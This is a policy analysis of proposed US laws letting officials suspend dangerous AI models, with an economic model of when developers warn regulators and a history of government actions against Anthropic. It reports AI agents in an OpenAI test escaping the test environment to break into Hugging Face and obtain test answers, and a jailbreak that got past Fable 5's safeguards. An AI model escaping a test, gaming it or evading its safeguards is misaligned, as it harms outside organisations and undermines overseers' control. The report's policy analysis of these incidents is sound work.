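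The bill's largest defect is that orders don't expire. The secretary's action must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill has no procedure for lifting an order after the company has fixed the problem. A company that found a good fix in the tenth week would have missed both deadlines and would depend on the secretary's goodwill.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $10 million per violation under the FRONTIER Act. Neither fine would necessarily deter a large developer. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) linked to a report that put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The larger fine would be about 11% of that daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, would probably matter more to the people deciding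 whether to comply.

### A narrow jailbreak that has hurt nobody

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order against Anthropic and the Hugging Face break-in. The text doesn't support this claim for the Anthropic case.

Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but no one has shown that anybody was hurt. The bill's list of covered incidents doesn't include jailbreaks. Homeland Security could argue that a jailbroken model is behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill gives as an example of loss of control. But the model would be doing what its user asked, which is hard to describe as loss of control. If the researchers found the jailbreak by attacking the model in a controlled setting, the exclusion for red-teaming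 would probably apply too. The secretary would have to wait until someone misused the jailbreak and the result fitted one of the four categories.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could have suspended Fable on 12 June by making a preliminary determination that its hacking abilities posed a risk on the required scale. The secretary would have had to describe that risk and state how Anthropic could get the order lifted. The secretary would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the jailbreak first, or explain in writing why not. Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks, so that chance might have been enough to avoid a suspension.

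A final order would have been harder to defend. Commerce would have needed to connect a narrow jailbreak to an incident that injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic would have replied that other models could produce the same results. One provision of the bill supports that reply, because it counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", and many of those models were on public sale. Another undercuts it, because the exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model". The drafters apparently didn't want one AI company to excuse itself by pointing to another. Their concern is reasonable, because otherwise every developer could use that excuse and the secretary could act against none of them, but it means Commerce could suspend one model while attackers got the same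 help from another.

### Agents that escape from a test

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face present the opposite problem. A model caused harm outside the company, but the harm began inside a test.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to this incident, as the bill's sponsors did. But the bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Unless the sponsors already knew about the incident, it influenced how they presented the bill more than how they wrote it, which may explain why the wording fits the case so poorly.

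The first difficulty is the bill's exclusion for testing. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, which is structured testing in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did, including the break-in, was part of the test because they were trying to get the answers to it. Homeland Security could reply that the exclusion stops applying once the model leaves the controlled environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", the phrase OpenAI would rely on.

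The government's reading is better. Lawmakers have good reason to exclude tests, since a company should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment without risking a shutdown. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and its servers were not part of any sealed environment. The bill could settle the matter by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects nobody outside it.

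A second difficulty is that the bill may not cover new or unreleased models. A company falls under the bill if it operates a "covered technology", makes "such technology" available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased, and the other, GPT-5.6, first went to customers in late June 2026. If each model has to meet the test separately, neither qualified in July, and no new model could qualify until the year after its release.

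That result would be absurd, and a court would probably look at the company's AI business as a whole. OpenAI would then be covered because of ChatGPT, and an order could also reach its unreleased models if they had cost enough to train. Homeland Security could also remove the doubt itself, because it would have to update the definition of a covered company by rule within 90 days. But the sponsors say the bill addresses future cases in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and OpenAI's lawyers would cite that to argue that it doesn't cover unreleased models.

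The FRONTIER Act handles both difficulties more easily. Section 8 expressly covers development and internal use, and neither the definition of catastrophic risk nor the emergency power excludes tests. The Act also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a model can do harm. The remaining question is whether the potential harm was large enough. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a company would have to report an escape even if it did no harm, while the emergency power requires a risk of catastrophe. That is a high bar, although Commerce would need to show only a risk. It could argue that agents able to break into one technology company could have done the same to a hospital network. This argument might well justify a provisional order in the first days. Once OpenAI had stopped the agents and repaired the test environment, Commerce would have needed new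 evidence for a 90-day final order.

Neither power would have helped until officials knew whose agents were involved. An order might have stopped the agents from later breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, but only if someone at OpenAI had told the government first.

### The other proposals

Congress has passed none of these proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse.

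The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change is that the bill would no longer override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The revised version keeps a federal power to block dangerous models.

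The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on the same day as Trahan's summary. By early December they had turned it into a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final text keeps those words, its trigger will require more urgency than the FRONTIER Act's, because the danger itself must be immediate, but it might also cover smaller harms. The outline calls for due process and would let states adopt stronger protections.

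Hashim and colleagues describe three serious frontier AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They consider the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act the strongest so far, and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

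Separate Senate negotiations have produced less. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but had not settled what "reasonable" meant. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were meeting this duty and could send government auditors to test their products.

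A duty of care deals with careless developers in ordinary times, so the negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, with some role for the federal courts. They had not agreed on its structure. It matters a good deal whether a judge must approve a block in advance or only hears the developer's challenge afterwards. The same part of the measure would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. In their letter of 16 September, ARI and the other signatories urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

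That day Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe came from these talks. Rozen also reported that Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law. Trump has since been more favorable to guardrails in some of his remarks, but on 19 November he again opposed "robust regulation".

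### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend the release or use of a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered outside evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. According to Tech Times UK, no other federal agency could suspend a model under the bill.

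The important difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act is that the draft requires a judge to act before a model is stopped. Critics attacked the draft's casualty threshold for letting an AI company decide how many deaths were acceptable, but the FRONTIER Act has the same figures, so the threshold can't be what makes the draft weaker. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He has a point, because Commerce stopped Fable in June without asking a judge. His comparison with today is less persuasive if the June order was unlawful, since a power that a court would strike down is a poor baseline. Anthropic soon said that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety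 bill after a safety backlash*).

### Speed and abuse

AI agents can do a lot of damage in a night, so officials sometimes have to act before they hear the developer's side. This is a good reason to let them issue an order first and hold the hearing later. It doesn't justify blocking judicial review for up to 45 days, as the FRONTIER Act would, because a judge can review an order already in force without delaying it.

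Approval in advance takes some time, though less than people often assume. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. A judge who had to rule overnight on a classified technical file would probably defer to the government, so the procedure would give the developer little protection. The judge might also refuse because the evidence was incomplete, as it often is early in an incident. Later review gives both sides time to prepare a proper case. In Anthropic's draft, the slower step may be waiting for an evaluator to complete an assessment.

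Early review would sometimes lead a judge to lift an order that should have stayed in place. In the invented figures used earlier, suspending a model cost $50 million a week and prevented weekly harm of $2 million in the mild case and $200 million in the bad case. Each week of a mistaken order in the mild case wastes $48 million, while each week without a justified order in the bad case loses $150 million. Early review is therefore worthwhile if judges end more than about three mistaken orders for every justified one they lift in error. That seems achievable if judges have to defer to the secretary on technical questions, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. For a possible pandemic the ratio would be far higher, so a judge should be slower to intervene.

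The danger of abuse is greatest when the government has another dispute with the developer, as it had with Anthropic in June over military uses of its models. A 45-day suspension just before a product launch could drive customers to a rival permanently, even if the government later withdrew the order. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to send Congress every order within three days, but only final orders have to be published. The government could issue and withdraw a provisional order against a model in internal use without the public knowing.

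A better design would combine parts of both House bills. The secretary could issue an order immediately, as both bills allow. The developer could challenge it in court on the first day, as under the Kill Switch Act, while the order stayed in force. The order would expire after 14 days unless the secretary justified it in writing. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule but allows 45 days. Fourteen days may be too short to investigate a complicated incident, so a judge could extend the order if the department showed that it was making progress.

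### Limits that would reassure a developer

The Kill Switch Act requires a company to report a covered incident within 15 days, and that report may contain all the evidence the secretary needs to issue a shutdown order with no end date. The secretary must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine for breaking the law, but the bill gives a company no credit for candour when the secretary decides whether to shut down its model.

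Some limits on the order would reassure the developer without making the public much less safe. The most important is a promise that the order will cover only what is dangerous, because a company is more willing to report a fault in one feature if it expects to lose only that feature. Stated conditions for lifting the order also help, since they let the company estimate how long a repair will take. Making the power exclusive to one department helps too, provided officials can't get around this by relabelling the danger. A company that has reached an understanding with Commerce doesn't want another department to shut its model down the next day.

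Other limits would reassure developers but leave the public less safe. Under the very high casualty thresholds in Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, officials would have no emergency power over a model that could injure 40 people. The developer would have less to fear from reporting such a danger, but the government could do less about it. A developer may also speak more freely if an order stays confidential, but customers may need to know about the danger, and outsiders can't detect abuse of an order they don't know exists.

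The most valuable protection for a developer that reports a problem should be the chance to fix it before an order takes effect. The FRONTIER Act provides notice for this purpose but lets the secretary withhold it when the danger is too close. A developer is therefore more likely to receive notice if it plays down an urgent danger than if it reports the danger frankly. Congress could correct this by guaranteeing even a few hours' notice to a developer that reported the danger itself and had already switched off the affected part of the model.

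## How penalties change a developer's decision to warn

A developer that finds a danger in its own model often has to choose between telling the government and keeping quiet. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the government's response to warnings affects that choice. Its letters are defined separately from those in the earlier test for suspending a model.

### The cost of warning and the cost of silence

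Let P be what a warning would cost the developer, including lost sales during a restriction, delays to its next product and legal fees. A developer that keeps quiet pays nothing unless someone finds out. Let q be the chance that someone does, and L the resulting loss, which might include fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the restriction that the developer was trying to avoid. Silence therefore costs q times L on average, and a developer that cares only about money warns if

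P < qL

Suppose a developer would lose $300 million (P) by warning the government about a problem with its model. If it stays silent, there is a 0.1 probability (q) that the problem is discovered, and the developer would then lose $2 billion (L). Silence costs $200 million on average, which is $100 million less than warning, so the developer says nothing. The government can reverse this by cutting P to $100 million, perhaps by asking for a repair instead of suspending the model. Or it can leave P at $300 million and raise q to 0.2, perhaps through inspections or by protecting employees who speak up, so that silence costs $400 million on average, more than warning.

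Milder restrictions can lead a developer to warn even if officials apply them to every developer. Suppose the restriction costs each developer $200 million less. P falls to $100 million and L falls to $1.8 billion. A silent developer has a one-in-ten chance of losing L, so silence has an expected cost of $180 million. This is more than the $100 million cost of warning, so the developer warns.

In practice, nobody at the company knows q. The company incurs P within weeks, while L may come years later under different managers. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch has an extra reason to say nothing.

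Most developers presumably also want to prevent harm for its own sake. Let A be the most a developer would pay to prevent the harm that its warning would prevent. It then warns if

P < qL + A

With the starting figures, A has to be more than $100 million. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might well pay that to prevent a serious attack, so the calculation doesn't imply that large developers will usually hide dangers. But A counts only the harm that the warning itself would prevent. A developer that can repair its model in an afternoon may see little reason to tell anyone, even if a rival's model has the same flaw. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may also believe that falling behind them would make the world less safe, and so feel fairly justified in keeping quiet.

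### What officials can infer from silence

Some economic theory suggests that governments needn't worry about penalties deterring developers from warning, because people will assume the worst if a developer stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can't lie about it. His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have mentioned them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers assume exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

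Economists call this unraveling. Sellers with the best products disclose first, the next best then disclose to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a wider class of cases in which an interested party tries to persuade a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated firm and its regulator. If the same happened with frontier models, officials would assume the worst about any developer that published no results on, say, whether its model helps people make nerve agents. Every developer with a better result would publish it, and the government wouldn't have to penalise anyone.

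But Milgrom's result requires a decision-maker who can tell when someone is withholding information, and officials usually can't. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information. Later economists built on one of them, that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any information. In that situation, a developer with a bad test result can stay silent and look like one that never ran the test.

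The size of this effect depends on how many developers have tested. Suppose one model in five has a particular danger, and developers publish only good results. If every developer has tested, every silent developer has a dangerous model. If 60% have tested, only 38% of the silent developers have one, and an official who assumed that a silent developer's model was dangerous would usually be wrong. If 95% have tested, the share rises to 83%. Officials would therefore learn a good deal from a rule that made developers list the tests they had run, even if the results stayed private.

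Such a list would help less if the tests were often inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an unclear one. Tests of frontier models often have this weakness, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

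### Looking less

A developer can also avoid having bad news to report by not looking for it. Suppose the law makes developers report every danger they find, and they obey. A test costs c and has a chance k of finding a danger. Finding it is worth v to the developer, which can fix the problem before it causes trouble, but reporting it costs P. The developer runs the test only if

kv > c + kP

Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of finding a danger, and finding one is worth $250 million to the developer. The test's average benefit is then $50 million. If reporting a danger costs nothing, the developer runs the test. If reporting brings a $300 million penalty, the average total cost rises to $70 million and the developer doesn't run it. Any danger then stays in the model undetected, and the developer has broken no reporting rule.

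Now suppose a developer can break the rule. After finding a danger, it warns or stays silent, whichever leaves it better off. The two ways of encouraging warnings then have opposite effects on testing.

| | After finding a danger | Average cost of each danger found | Average gain from running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | Keeps quiet | $200 million | Zero |
| P cut to $100 million | Warns | $100 million | $20 million |
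| q raised to 0.2 | Warns | $300 million | Minus $20 million |

Raising q or cutting P makes the developer honest about the problems it finds. But raising q also makes it stop looking for them, while cutting P gives it more reason to look.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines the same problem with ordinary products, comparing firms that must disclose what they know about a product's risks with firms that may keep quiet. Firms that must disclose learn less, because they can't hide a bad result, and either rule can be better for society. The paper's case for voluntary disclosure is that firms investigate more, so they find and announce more good news. That does little for an official who needs to hear the bad news. The basic analysis leaves out repairs, which are probably a better reason to want developers to test even when they won't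 report. A developer that finds a danger and quietly fixes it still makes the public safer.

Less testing doesn't always harm the public. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. For example, a developer might pay for ten evaluations and publish only the two most flattering. The public would lose little if the developer stopped testing this way. The tests worth protecting are those that can lead to a repair or a useful warning.

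The government could require those tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if it could perfectly control how firms gather information, it should make them disclose all of it. But actual rules cover only part of what a firm could investigate. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test against a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. A developer could likewise run every test on an official list while making little effort to draw out what its model can do. An inspector can more easily check whether a test took place than whether the staff tried hard.

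### Vaguer wording

A developer that does report can protect itself by being vague. Officials need its opinion on how serious a danger is but often can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this kind of communication, which economists call cheap talk because a misleading statement is no harder to make than an honest one. It found that the informed side reports only a broad category, and that the categories become finer as the two sides' interests get closer.

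Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and officials try to match the severity of their response to the danger. The developer always wants a response 10 points milder. If officials took reported figures at face value, a developer that knew the danger was 60 would report 50. Officials would learn to add 10. Developers would then understate by more, and the figures would soon carry no information about the danger.

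Two broad categories can still work. Developers call dangers from 0 to 70 "moderate" and those from 70 to 100 "severe", and officials respond at the middle of each range, 35 or 85. A developer with a danger of exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers below 70 prefer to say "moderate", and those above 70 prefer to say "severe" because a response of 35 would be too weak even for them, so nobody gains by using the wrong word. But officials respond to every "moderate" danger as if it were 35, even when it is 69.

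If the developer and officials were only 3 points apart, four categories could work in the same way. If they were 25 points apart, even two categories would fail, and officials would learn nothing from the wording. Adding punishment to the measures needed to remove a danger pushes the two sides further apart, so a government that does this should expect vaguer warnings.

Developers that report vaguely may also test less thoroughly. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, extends the theory to a sender who must first get the information, usually at a cost. A developer that expects to report only "moderate" or "severe" has little reason to pay for a test precise enough to tell 40 from 60.

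Real warnings usually mix opinion with evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from theories like Grossman's, in which people can withhold information but not lie. Officials can repeat a jailbreak to see whether it works, but they have no such test for the developer's estimate of how soon attackers will find it. Developers can also choose which evidence to present. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will supply the most favourable ones. A small government testing centre that receives a thousand pages from a developer has much the same problem.

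### Promises the government may not keep

A government could reduce P by promising to treat developers mildly if they warn. But its main reason for mildness is to get developers to talk, and that reason disappears once they have warned. Officials then have the information and only have to decide what to do about the model.

In the bad case used earlier to test suspension, switching off the model each week prevented $200 million of harm and cost its users $50 million. An official who kept a promise to leave that model running would give up a net benefit of $150 million a week, and would have to explain the decision if an attack followed. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government would gain if developers believed its promise, but would later have a reason to break it.

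Suppose officials promise to keep P at $100 million, but the developer thinks they might impose the usual $300 million restriction anyway. Silence costs $200 million, so the developer warns only if it thinks the officials are more likely than not to keep their promise. Officials have the most to gain by breaking the promise when the danger is gravest, so it is least believable in the cases where a government most needs a warning.

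Reputation helps if officials expect to need many more warnings, but less so if they will leave office next year or if one department makes the promise and another can ignore it.

Officials would be foolish to promise never to restrict a model after a warning, because the purpose of warnings is to let them act. But parts of P, such as a suspension that continues after the developer has repaired the model, may do nothing to remove the danger. Developers are more likely to believe a promise to give up such measures, since officials would gain little by breaking it.

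### Leniency and carelessness

Leniency may invite carelessness. A developer that can escape punishment by reporting a danger has less reason to prevent it in the first place.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell answered a version of this objection in 1994, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They showed that a government can charge offenders who report themselves about as much as they would pay, on average, if they stayed silent. With the starting figures, silence costs the developer $200 million on average, so officials could set the cost of reporting at $190 million. The developer would report to save $10 million, but a dangerous model would still cost it almost as much as before, so it would have almost as much reason to be careful. Officials would also save the effort of investigating developers that come forward.

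This answers the objection only for small discounts. At $190 million, the developer gains only $2 million on average by running the test, so a slightly more expensive test wouldn't be worthwhile. Cutting P to $100 million raises the gain to $20 million, but it also halves the expected cost of each danger the developer finds. A government that wants thorough testing may have to accept that developers will be somewhat less cautious. It could refuse leniency to reckless developers, but that would give them more reason to hide their mistakes, and reckless developers probably make more mistakes.

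Kaplow and Shavell's argument also fits frontier models imperfectly. They assume that offenders know what they have done, but a developer has to look for dangers. A government can set a fine at whatever level encourages reporting, but it has less freedom to choose the cost of a restriction. If only a suspension costing the developer $300 million would protect the public, officials can't reduce that cost to $190 million without leaving some of the danger in place.

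### Heavier penalties for concealment

Some would punish concealment more severely, so that developers would still report however much officials restricted their models. If the penalty L rises from $2 billion to $4 billion, silence costs the developer an average of $400 million, and it warns.

The fines that Congress is considering are much too small to close the $100 million gap in the example. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a $10 million fine like the one in the FRONTIER Act adds only $1 million to the average cost of silence. The threat of prison for wilful violations might matter more to the managers who decide whether to report.

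Much larger fines would discourage testing just as a higher q does. The developer would have to report any danger it found, at a cost of $300 million, so running the test would lose it $20 million on average. Managers might also avoid putting suspicions in writing, because a prosecutor usually has to prove they knew of the danger. Heavy penalties for concealment therefore work best when the government also requires tests and keeps the cost of reporting low.

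Penalties for concealment can make silence more attractive. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) analyses a seller who must pay the buyer damages if an investigator later discovers that the seller hid bad news. Because buyers expect this compensation, they will pay more when the seller has said nothing. Sellers therefore disclose less often as the damages or the chance of discovery increases.

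This result holds only while the damages a seller expects to pay are smaller than the amount by which the buyer overpaid. Beyond that point, sellers with bad news prefer to disclose it. The result also depends on the money going to the buyer, so it doesn't apply to fines paid to a government. It could matter if AI companies' customers gained a right to compensation, because a bank that expected a payout after an attack might worry less about what the developer hadn't told it.

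### Warnings as publicity

Some warnings benefit the developer that gives them. In April Anthropic warned that an early version of Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, so customers and investors also learned that Anthropic had built such a model. Ding (2026) recalls in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He was talking about a competitor, so his motives deserve some suspicion too. A developer might also warn about a whole class of models hoping for new rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

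When a warning brings enough publicity, P becomes negative and the developer profits by warning. Officials then have good reason to be sceptical. A warning that costs a developer $300 million is hard to dismiss as advertising, and warnings lose some of this credibility as the government reduces their cost. But a flaw can be real whatever the developer's motives. If a warning comes with evidence that officials can test, the developer doesn't need to lose money to show that it is sincere.

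In Ding's analysis of a race between two developers, a warning gets defenders to reduce a danger, but it also suggests to the rival that the developer that gave it has made progress. The rival may then speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. Developers with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In one invented example, 18% of the advanced developers that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others.

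Ding finds that if a developer's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on average. Otherwise the developer wouldn't accept the drawbacks of warning. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity and legal safe harbours, remove that guarantee. In the example, a 75% increase in the total benefit from reporting raises the reporting rates to 33% and 50%. But the chance that the rival speeds up after a warning rises from 61% to 100%, and the warnings now make an accident more likely.

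This result is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce the penalties for warning, especially when warnings are public. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example with the smaller reward, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and reporting reduces accident risk more than six times as much as before. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that although developers may be more willing to let in outside assessors if nobody publishes the findings, they then face no public pressure to deal with serious problems. Ding assumes that every warning comes with solid evidence, so the analysis doesn't cover exaggerated ones.

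### Reports from rivals

A rival that tests a developer's model may find a danger and tell the government, as Amazon apparently did with Fable 5. AI companies have the skill to find such dangers and a commercial reason to look. If a rival has an independent one-in-ten chance of exposing a danger, q rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and the expected cost of silence rises to $380 million. Warning costs $300 million, so the developer is better off warning.

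Rivals' reports also make it riskier for a developer to skip testing. A developer can be penalized for concealment only if it knows about a danger, but a rival can expose a danger that the developer never looked for. Suppose the resulting restriction costs the developer $300 million no matter who reports the danger. With the earlier figures for testing, the developer does better to test and report what it finds than to skip testing if outsiders have more than a one-in-three chance of finding the danger.

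But a rival can also abuse the system without lying. Nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, so a company can search a competitor's model until it finds one, then report it without mentioning that its own model has the same weakness. Suppose the competitor's suspension would bring the company $100 million in new business, and one such report in five leads to a suspension. Each report is then worth $20 million on average, far more than it costs to find a narrow jailbreak. A penalty for false reports wouldn't deter this, because the report is true.

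Officials can protect themselves by trying the same jailbreak on other models, including the reporting company's, and by hearing from the accused developer before they act. If these checks reduced the chance of an unjustified suspension to one in fifty, the report would be worth only $2 million to the reporting company. Officials could also make companies declare what they stand to gain. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would be unwise because they would also stop rivals from reporting real dangers.

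Rivals might also learn not to report each other, for fear of being reported in return. In that case, q can fall back to 0.1 without any agreement between them. The government would then have to rely on its own testers, independent researchers and the developers' employees.

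## Government penalties against companies that warn or refuse

When a government acts against a company that has recently warned it, officials may believe the warning and restrict the model to keep people safe. Or they may be punishing the company for speaking, or pursuing a separate dispute with it. The company loses money in every case, so other companies may find it hard to tell why the government acted.

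### Telling a restriction from a punishment

The usual test is whether the government would have done the same thing if the company had kept quiet. American courts take it from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), in which an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a staff dress code. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that he first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would not have rehired him anyway. Without that defence, a bad teacher could protect his job by criticising the school, and a company could similarly protect a dangerous model from restriction by criticising the government.

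Warnings complicate this test because they also carry information. Without the warning, officials might have done nothing simply because they didn't know about the danger. The fairer comparison is with what they would have done if they had learned the same facts from their own tests. Any restriction they would still have imposed is a response to the danger, and anything beyond it is a penalty for speaking. Detecting a reprisal for another dispute requires a different comparison, with what officials would have done if that dispute had never happened.

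### The Mythos disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an early version of Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that no major operating system or browser was free of them. Habtoor Research reports that Mythos took complete control of ten fully updated systems during one of the company's own tests. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but shared it with more than 40 technology companies and some government agencies so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

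The government first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by cooperating with the company, although it was already fighting Anthropic in two courts over military uses of its models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let outsiders use Mythos, and Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April. The order also cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model.

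Officials became more alarmed as they learned what Mythos could do. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner was relaying a secondhand account, so "almost all" may be inexact. Vice President JD Vance told Altman, Amodei and other chief executives that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants faster than local governments could respond. The executive order that followed on 2 June set up a voluntary review. The Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement.

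The executive order looks like a response to a warning that officials believed. It applied to every developer with a sufficiently capable model, including Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic's candour probably led the government to issue the order sooner, but the government's own tests would have alarmed officials no matter which company had built Mythos.

The export-control order of 12 June is harder to classify. It followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, so it was probably not a punishment for what Anthropic had said in April. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable quarrel with that company, which suggests a general worry about cyber abilities. Anthropic's harsher treatment may reflect the earlier dispute, or only that its model was already on sale. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, but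 thinks this one's record of retaliation leaves little reason to trust its motives.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

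In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions on use. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

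Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

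Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. This was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

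Anthropic called that episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use. Anthropic also showed that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. Michael later explained that by an "approval role" he meant a proposal under which officials would phone Anthropic for exceptions to its two restrictions. A military commander could reasonably dislike that contract term, but this is very different from fearing sabotage.

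The department designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions reviewed | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's to contractors | None |
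| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Did speech cause the action? | Yes | No, the refusal of a contract term did |
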